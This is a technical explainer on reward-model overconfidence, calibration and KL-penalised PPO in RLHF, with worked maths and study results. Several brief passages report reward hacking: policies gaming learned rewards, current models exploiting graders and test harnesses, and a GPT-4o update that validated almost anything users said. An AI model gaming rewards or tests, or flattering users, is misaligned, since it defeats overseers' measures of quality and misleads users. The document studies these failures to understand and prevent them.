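# Reward-model overconfidence and policy collapse in PPO for language models

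## How PPO trains a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns from these comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment.

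A characteristic failure of this method is policy collapse, in which the model ends up producing a few degenerate outputs whatever the prompt. The average score climbs throughout training, so the run looks successful from that curve alone, but the samples grow repetitive until the model answers with one string over and over. In *Lecture 9* of his 2026 course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in which the model repeats the word "Javascript", separated by commas, for the whole output. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tracked repetition during training in models that practised reasoning against a learned score, using a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as word sequences recur. Under two of the scoring methods it compared, reward rose quickly while the text turned repetitive and accuracy on the task fell.

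### From comparisons to a score

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented the whole pipeline in unusual detail in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, so their settings make a good running example. They used open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to rebuild a 2020 OpenAI project that taught language models to summarise Reddit posts.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The first stage of the pipeline, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on human-written examples of the task, here 116,722 posts with their summaries. Reinforcement learning then changes one copy of the resulting model, called the policy. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen, and researchers measure how far the policy drifts from it.

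In the second stage, labellers see two summaries of the same post and mark the one they prefer. The reward model here learns from 92,858 of these choices. It starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model, with an added layer that turns the network's internal state at each token into a single number. Huang and colleagues use only the number at the special token that marks the end of the text. The numbers at earlier tokens are nearly all negative, but they are meaningless because training doesn't optimize them.

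What ties the scores to the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning ratings into the odds of winning a comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 predicts an even split between the two responses. A gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 4 predicts 98%. Training minimises the average log loss over the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected:

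$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response leads by 2, the pair costs 0.13. If it trails by 2, the pair costs 2.13.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Huang and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written summaries average zero. The scale does matter, because the gap between two responses' rewards is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that the first is preferred to the second. Doubling every gap keeps the ranking of responses the same but changes every predicted probability except 50%.

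On held-out comparisons, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the summary labellers preferred 69% of the time, and the 1-billion-parameter model did so 63% of the time. The test was hard because the held-out pairs came from 241 different pairings of summary-writing systems, compared with 47 in the training data. Still, even the larger model disagreed with the labellers on almost a third of the pairs, and the next stage trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score.

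### The penalty on drift

In the third stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well. Left to itself this would push the policy anywhere the score was high, including into text unlike anything the labellers ever compared. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

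Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale whose unit is the nat. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between nats and points of reward. Huang and colleagues use 0.05, so one point of reward pays for 20 nats. That is a long way to travel: a response 20 nats out is about 485 million times likelier under the policy than under the reference model. (The objective has an exact optimum, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them.)

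A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. PPO uses this to turn the objective into a stream of small rewards. For the token at position $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens,

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

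Each token receives a KL penalty, and the reward model's score is added at the last token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.3, the penalty is $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward. In one summary that Huang and colleagues logged, the final token had a score of 4.50 and the other entries were KL penalties. Suppose such a summary ran to the full 53 tokens their setup allowed, and the policy made every token twice as likely as the reference model did. The penalties would total 1.84, leaving a net reward of 2.66.

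A response that never reaches its end token has no valid score, because the reward model was trained only on complete texts. The original OpenAI code apparently gave such responses a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages rambling, and the rebuild does the same.

This per-token penalty on the fine-tuned model is still widely used to guard against reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) credits the penalty with reducing the problem significantly, but objects that it also prevents changes that would have been improvements. The penalty can't distinguish reward hacking from improvement because it is calculated from two sets of probabilities, without any measure of quality.

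### Value, advantage and clipping

A score given after 53 tokens provides little information about which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model, to predict at each token the total reward still to come. Huang and colleagues initialize it with the reward model's weights, which makes the policy's early updates more useful. After training, the value model works rather like a reward model that scores unfinished text.

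Comparing successive predictions gives the advantage, which is how much better a sampled token turned out than the value model expected. Say the value model predicts 2.0 before a token and 2.6 after it, and the token pays a KL charge of 0.03. The surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t = -0.03 + 2.6 - 2.0 = 0.57.$$

A token's advantage is its own surprise plus the surprises at later tokens, each discounted by a further factor of 0.95 in these settings. The implementation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. The rescaling can't correct for a reward model's inflated scores, because the score and the KL penalties have already been added together, and rescaling the sum doesn't change their proportions.

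PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates, four in this case, and that is risky when the policy changes a lot between them, since the samples then come from a policy that no longer exists. Clipping deals with this. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and let $A_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

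$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2.$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.36 doesn't improve the objective any further. If its advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering its probability below 0.24. Beyond these limits, the token contributes no gradient to the objective.

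Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but only the KL penalty penalises total drift, so clipping alone is not a safeguard against collapse. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats them as two separate layers of regularisation. Clipping measures distance from the previous policy, which produced the current batch, so its starting point moves with every batch. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, which stays fixed. A token whose probability rose 20% per batch would go from one in a million to near certainty in about 76 batches, and a run of a million samples in batches of 512 has more than 1,900 batches.

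In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs in the same project, the total KL penalty was too small to matter. KL divergence reached roughly 50 and 85 nats, but the penalty subtracted only about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. These runs still ended with higher penalised reward than the others, so, as Huang and colleagues observe, the optimisation itself had worked correctly. The summaries, however, were visibly broken, with words run together without spaces. A GPT model acting as judge preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, but the 1-billion-parameter reward model had agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons to begin with, so a low score from a GPT judge was likely anyway.

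### Overfitting, overconfidence and over-optimisation

Writers on RLHF often run these words together, and the remedies for them differ.

A reward model overfits when it fits its training comparisons so closely that its loss on held-out comparisons rises. Suppose a second pass through the data cuts the training loss from 0.55 to 0.35 but raises the held-out loss from 0.62 to 0.70. The model has memorised particular pairs, and its held-out loss is now slightly worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair.

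A reward model is overconfident when the gaps between its rewards are too large. If people prefer one summary to another 70 times in 100, the gap that matches their preference is 0.85. A reward model that gives a gap of 4 predicts 98%. It still ranks the summaries correctly, so the error doesn't lower its accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model. Multiplying every score by three would also leave accuracy unchanged, but it would turn a 73% prediction into a 95% one. One can detect overconfidence by plotting the share of correct predictions against the gap and comparing the result with the sigmoid curve. When Huang and colleagues did this, accuracy rose with the gap, as it should, but the points deviated from the curve.

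Over-optimisation happens later, when training the policy raises the learned reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting because an overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy does improve at what the reward measures, but the reward is the wrong measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an AI agent trained on a reward for how it behaved. The agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8% around step 500. By step 1,000, the training score had reached 0.50 but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, and collapsed again after the engineers doubled the maximum response length, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

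Detecting over-optimisation requires a second measure of quality. Because human judgement is too expensive to use throughout training, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), as summarised by Lambert, replaced it with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then trained the policy against a proxy alone. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell. With a larger proxy, the fall came later and was more gradual.

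The three faults can make one another worse. An overfitted reward model is often overconfident, and overconfidence makes over-optimisation easier because the inflated reward gaps outweigh the KL penalty. But each fault can occur without the others. A well-calibrated reward model can still be wrong about text that no labeller saw. According to Lambert, it is an open research question which kind of error produces which failure in practice.

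### Where learned rewards remain in use

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, complained that RLHF could not run for long before the model gamed the reward model. He saw no objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. For tasks that do have one, such as those in mathematics and programming, the field has largely moved away from learned reward models. A checker can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests, and reinforcement learning on these verifiable rewards now trains reasoning models. Lambert notes that many of those runs drop the KL penalty. His lecture also describes current models exploiting flaws in graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

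Learned rewards are still used where nobody can write a program to check the output, as with tone, helpfulness and open-ended writing. For preference tuning, some open recipes, such as Tülu 3, replace PPO with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. But some products are still trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o of 25 April 2025 included a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during reinforcement learning that signal outweighed the main rewards. The updated model validated almost anything users told it. Offline benchmarks had looked good, but OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

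In a newer variant, a language model grades each response against a written rubric, but training can still make the output repetitive. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repeated word sequences in the output of a 4-billion-parameter model. An existing rubric-based method raised the repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper's own method, which rewards responses through pairwise comparison and introduces the rubrics in stages, lowered the score to 7.52.

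## How a reward model becomes overconfident

### A loss with no lowest point

When a reward model ranks a training pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores still lowers its loss. Write $\Delta$ for that gap, counted as positive when the response the labeller chose is ahead. The loss on the pair and its slope are

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta) = \log(1+e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

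The sigmoid stays below 1 at every finite gap, so the slope of the loss is always negative, and no finite gap minimizes the loss on a pair with a single label. The slope does approach zero quickly, going from −0.5 at a gap of 0 to −0.12 at 2 and −0.018 at 4.

A flexible network can also widen many score gaps at once. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final hidden state, its internal representation of the prompt and response, so doubling those numbers doubles every gap. If the model already ranks all its training pairs as the labellers did, doubling lowers the loss on every pair, even though the model has learned nothing new about the responses.

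### Why accuracy misses the problem

Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B. If $\Delta$ is now A's lead over B, the expected loss on a new person's label is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.75\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.25\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - 0.75.$$

This loss does have a minimum, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$. The right gap is therefore $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and the expected loss there is 0.56.

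With a gap of 5, the model predicts that 99.3% of people prefer A, but only three quarters do. The loss is 0.007 for each person who prefers A and 5.007 for each person who doesn't, which averages to 1.26. Predicting 50% would give a loss of only 0.69. In this example, any gap above about 2.4 gives a higher loss than that.

Accuracy is 75% at both gaps, so a benchmark that reports accuracy alone can't reveal overconfidence.

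Trained models also show that more accurate ranking does not always come with more accurate gap sizes. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with variants of direct preference optimisation, which uses the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. It then compared the models' reward gaps with differences between quality scores from language-model graders. One variant had the best accuracy on test comparisons, about eight percentage points above the nearest baseline. Another was less accurate, but its gaps tracked the score differences better and it generated better responses.

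How much overconfidence matters depends on how the scores are used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is true for picking the best of several finished responses, since stretching the scale doesn't change which one scores highest. PPO combines the score with a KL penalty, so the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

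### Where the excess confidence comes from

Most preference datasets hold one label per pair, and the loss treats that label as certain. Sun and colleagues model each annotator as judging a response by its true value plus a personal bias, then picking the response that comes out higher. Each annotator's choice on a given pair is therefore fixed, and the label is random only because of which annotator sees the pair. If the differences in bias between the two responses follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the share of annotators choosing response A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. A single label doesn't record this share, so an "A" on a pair that splits annotators 75 to 25 looks the same as an "A" on a pair that splits them 99 to 1.

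Collecting a few more labels per pair only partly prevents overconfidence. On a pair that splits people 75 to 25, four independent annotators will all agree about 32% of the time, and for a unanimous pair, again, no finite reward gap minimises the loss. (If everyone does prefer the same response, no finite gap is correct, a case Azar and colleagues analysed.) The loss also treats every pair the same, however much better the chosen response was. In *ChARM*, a paper on reward models for role-playing characters, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that this uniform treatment can lead to overfitting, particularly when the labels are noisy.

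Labels on open-ended text are noisy. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when giving a single overall preference, 69.00% when judging helpfulness alone, and 66.53% when judging safety. Suppose agreement means the chance that two workers pick the same response, and that every pair of responses is equally contested. If a share $p$ of workers prefers the more popular response, two workers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 61.65% then implies that $p$ is about 74% and the correct reward gap is about 1.05. This is close to the 75% example, and a typical gap of 4 or 5 on such data would be far too large.

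Label noise also lowers accuracy if the reward model memorises it. On pairs that split annotators 75 to 25, a quarter of single labels favour the less popular response, so a model that reproduces every label will match a new annotator's choice only 62.5% of the time. Stretching the reward scale alone would leave accuracy at 75%, so a drop like this points to memorised labels.

Preference datasets also contain few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot arenas, which use the same Bradley-Terry formula to rank whole language models. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N \log N$. The reward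 model must therefore generalise from similar responses, and where there are few of these, the data do little to limit its scores.

The Bradley-Terry loss is still sound in principle. Sun and colleagues prove that its predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is smooth enough and the network is suitably restricted. But that guarantee is for large datasets and carefully fitted networks, while practitioners have limited data and must decide how long to train on it.

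Repeated passes through the same data, called epochs, make overconfidence worse because the model ranks fewer training pairs wrongly, and those pairs limit the gaps. In a simplified case, the model gives every pair a gap of the same size and ranks a share $p$ of its training pairs as the labellers did. The loss on the pairs it gets wrong increases as the gap grows, so training settles at a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. As the model memorises more labels, $p$ rises and so does this gap. The table assumes that accuracy on new labels stays at 75% throughout, which is optimistic for a model that is memorising noise.

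| Share of training pairs ranked as labelled | Gap that minimises training loss | Held-out loss at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.16 |
| 100% | no finite gap | grows without limit |

Real networks give different pairs different gaps, but the gaps still widen, because once a network ranks nearly all the training pairs correctly, little in the training loss keeps them from growing. This can happen early. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) found that reward models deteriorated after a single epoch.

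### Growth in the hidden state

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the network the gaps grow. The score is $r(x,y) = W \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $W$ is the weight vector of the added scoring layer. A training step on one pair moves the chosen response's hidden state in the direction of $W$ and the rejected response's hidden state in the opposite direction, both in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$.

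The usual random initialisation gives $W$ a length (its norm) of about 1, and Hong and colleagues found that it stays near 1 during training. The gap can't exceed the length of $W$ multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states, so a gap of 5 needs hidden states at least 5 units apart. The growth therefore has to come from the hidden states. Their norms spread out, with some responses ending up much longer than others, and Hong and colleagues identify this spread as the main reason the reward model generalises badly. (They call the problem reward-model over-optimisation, but what they define is overfitting.)

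The diagnosis was tested by training reward models with different losses on labels from an existing "gold" reward model. A variant that should increase the spread was consistently less accurate than the standard loss. A hinge loss, which puts a hard limit on the growth, sometimes did better than the standard loss on responses from unfamiliar language models. Normalising away the norm did worse in every test, which suggests that the norm also carries useful information about quality.

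Their own remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$ when the rewards in a training batch don't sum to zero. The reward model trained this way agreed best with the gold model in all four test conditions, which combined familiar and unfamiliar prompts with familiar and unfamiliar response models.

It is less clear that the penalty corrects overconfidence as such. If a pair's two rewards have midpoint $m$ and gap $\Delta$, their sum is

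$$\left(m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) + \left(m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) = 2m.$$

A pair with rewards of 6 and −6 adds nothing to the penalty, despite the large gap of 12 between them, because the two rewards sum to zero. The penalty can therefore restrain gaps only indirectly, through the weights and hidden states that all the rewards share.

The accuracy results are mixed. Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with three settings of $\lambda$ and compared them with a published model trained on the same preference data without the penalty. They tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

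| Reward model | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A stronger penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy pairs, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well the trained policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

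They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method simpler than PPO. The gold reward stopped improving in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. In a separate run with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the regularised version cut the average response length from 2,180 to 1,337. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.41% to 9.02%. The 7% increase given in the paper's abstract is relative; the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points. The drop in length is the more striking result, since reward models often favour longer responses even when they are no better.

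### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people actually agree with it. Among all the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by predicted probability and takes a weighted average of the mismatch in each bin:

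$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ the total. Say a model makes 600 predictions averaging 65%, of which 62% turn out right, and 400 averaging 95%, of which 80% turn out right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.078$. Most of the error comes from the confident predictions. The absolute value hides the direction, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE, and one has to look at the bins to tell.

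Early large reward models were not always overconfident. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted accuracy against the score gap for Anthropic's reward models, which the company called preference models. Those trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning their score gaps were slightly too small for their accuracy.

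Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further reinforcement learning once the policy's scores were high, because in a calibrated model each further point of lead adds less to a response's chance of being preferred. Going from a lead of 4 to a lead of 5 adds only about one percentage point.

More recent measurements vary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on the benchmark RewardBench for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident in their high-confidence predictions. The researchers chose their training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, so these figures show what is achievable when settings are chosen with some care. The researchers also suggest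 that larger models are more overconfident, but they inferred this from a levelling-off in a combined score.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much larger error, 26.7%, for a 32-billion-parameter baseline on RewardBench. The paper's own models, which predict a probability for each quality rating, had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. These are errors in the models' confidence that a response is bad, normal or good, so they can't be compared directly with errors in pairwise probabilities. The paper's models were also far more accurate, at up to 90.9% compared with the baseline's 69.6%, and better ranking may explain much of the drop in error.

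*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest survey. It covers the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, except two whose scores don't translate into probabilities. Most of the benchmark's prompts come with four responses, one of them correct. Thies and colleagues used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, to convert each reward model's four scores into the probability that each response is the best. They then computed the ECE with ten bins.

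Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but some ranked higher on one measure than on the other. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can ruin an answer. RewardBench 2 marks answers as right or wrong, so a reward model that accurately predicts divided human opinion could look underconfident on it. Thies and colleagues leave open how miscalibration affects language models trained with these rewards.

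### Wrong scale and wrong ranking

An overconfident reward model can rank responses correctly but exaggerate the differences between their scores. If it scores response A 5 points above response B when the correct gap is 1.10, dividing every score by about 4.5 corrects the prediction without changing any ranking. Minimising the loss on held-out comparisons gives an estimate of the divisor.

Dividing a reward model's scores by a positive constant can't correct a wrong ranking. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, but the model scores B 5 points higher. The expected loss is 3.76. Shrinking the scores brings the loss down towards 0.69, the loss from predicting 50%, but B stays ahead. Correcting the ranking requires different information, such as new comparisons or training that changes which features of the text the model relies on.

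Some ranking errors come from the comparisons themselves. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof about preferences that depend on something the model doesn't observe, such as who is asking. When the pairs are drawn uniformly, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average probability of winning (the Borda count) rather than by their average value to people. Suppose A is worth 2 points more than B to 60% of people and 5 points less to the other 40%. On average, A is worse by 0.8 points. But A wins about 53% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model ranks it first. The model can therefore get the ranking by average value wrong even when its predicted probability is perfectly calibrated.

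Other ranking errors appear when the text is unlike the training data. Hong and colleagues measured how well reward models' rankings agreed with their gold model's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For one standard reward model, τ was 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar language models and 0.587 on new prompts answered by unfamiliar ones. PPO creates a similar situation because the policy's responses change during training.

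*reWordBench* (2025) tested the same weakness by altering inputs in ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing them. Leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and the researchers suggest that high scores on standard benchmarks may partly reflect overfitting.

ECE alone can't distinguish a reward scale that is too large from a ranking that has failed. For example, a model might have an average reward gap of 3 on both familiar and unfamiliar text, which corresponds to a prediction of 95%, but be right 80% of the time on familiar text and 50% on unfamiliar text. Both sets of predictions look overconfident, but a single divisor large enough to correct the unfamiliar set would shrink nearly all the useful differences in the familiar one to almost nothing. Plotting accuracy against the gap separately for each kind of text helps identify the fault. The scale is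 too large if accuracy rises with the gap but stays below the predicted curve, and the ranking has failed if accuracy stays near 50% however wide the gap.

The remedies differ accordingly. Rescaling takes little compute and needs only a held-out set that resembles the text to be scored. For ranking errors on new text, Bai and colleagues recommended continuing to update the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. *reWordBench* instead trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This training roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult group of conversations and also helped against other kinds of alteration. When the researchers used the more robust model to choose responses or train on them, the results beat those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

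## How large reward gaps weaken the KL penalty

### The optimal policy

The objective behind PPO, average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. That solution shows how wide a reward gap must be to overwhelm the penalty. For a single prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

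where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove this in a few lines. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

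$Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$, not on the policy. The last KL term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward gap between them,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

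Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{\Delta}$ is the predicted odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $y$ over $y'$ by $e^{\Delta}$ raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose people prefer $y$ 70% of the time, so the correct gap is about 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.05$, the setting in the summarisation project, that factor is raised to the 20th power, which gives about 23 million. So even a well-calibrated reward model changes the odds by a large factor at the usual coefficients. At the same $\beta$, an overconfident gap of 4 would give a factor of about $5.5 \times 10^{34}$.

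*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. On this reading, setting $\beta = 0.05$ amounts to counting the same evidence 20 times. The paper also cautions that PPO and related algorithms only approximate this objective. A real run may also stop well short of $\pi^*$, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to the policy at any particular step.

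### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

If one multiplies every reward by a constant $c$, the exponent in the formula changes from $r/\beta$ to

$$\frac{c\,r}{\beta} = \frac{r}{\beta/c}.$$

Tripling the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by three. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides its objective by the reward scale, so that only the ratio of the KL coefficient to that scale remains.

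If a reward model gives a gap of 5 where the correct gap is 1.10, and stretches every other gap by the same factor, then setting $\beta$ to 0.05 gives the same optimal policy that a calibrated reward model would give at 0.011. For the same reason, a value of $\beta$ copied from another project is hard to interpret unless the two reward models share a scale.

Two runs with the same optimum can still follow different training paths. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the frozen reference model with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, the exponents add up, so $k$ rounds at $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward followed this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than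 with a lower $\beta$. The paper attributes this difference to training dynamics.

### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose the reference model gives some degenerate response a probability of $10^{-6}$. The reward model scores it $d$ points above the ordinary responses, which all have the same score. Its share of the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(\text{degenerate}) = \frac{10^{-6}\, e^{d/\beta}}{10^{-6}\, e^{d/\beta} + (1 - 10^{-6})}.$$

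| Gap $d$ | Share at $\beta = 0.5$ | Share at $\beta = 0.1$ | Share at $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta$ at which the share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 99.8% | over 99.99% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.2% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.36 |

The degenerate response gets half of the policy's probability when $\beta = d/\ln(10^6)$, or about $d/13.8$. At $\beta = 0.1$, its share rises from 10% to 90% as the reward gap $d$ widens from 1.16 to 1.60, so a modest increase in overconfidence can turn a mostly sensible policy into a mostly degenerate one.

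A policy that always produces a single response with probability $10^{-6}$ under the reference model has a KL divergence of $\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8 nats, from that model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is 1.38 points of reward. In general, the penalty for collapsing onto a response $y$ is $\beta \ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. This penalty stays the same however high the response scores, so the reward gap, which has no upper limit, can exceed it.

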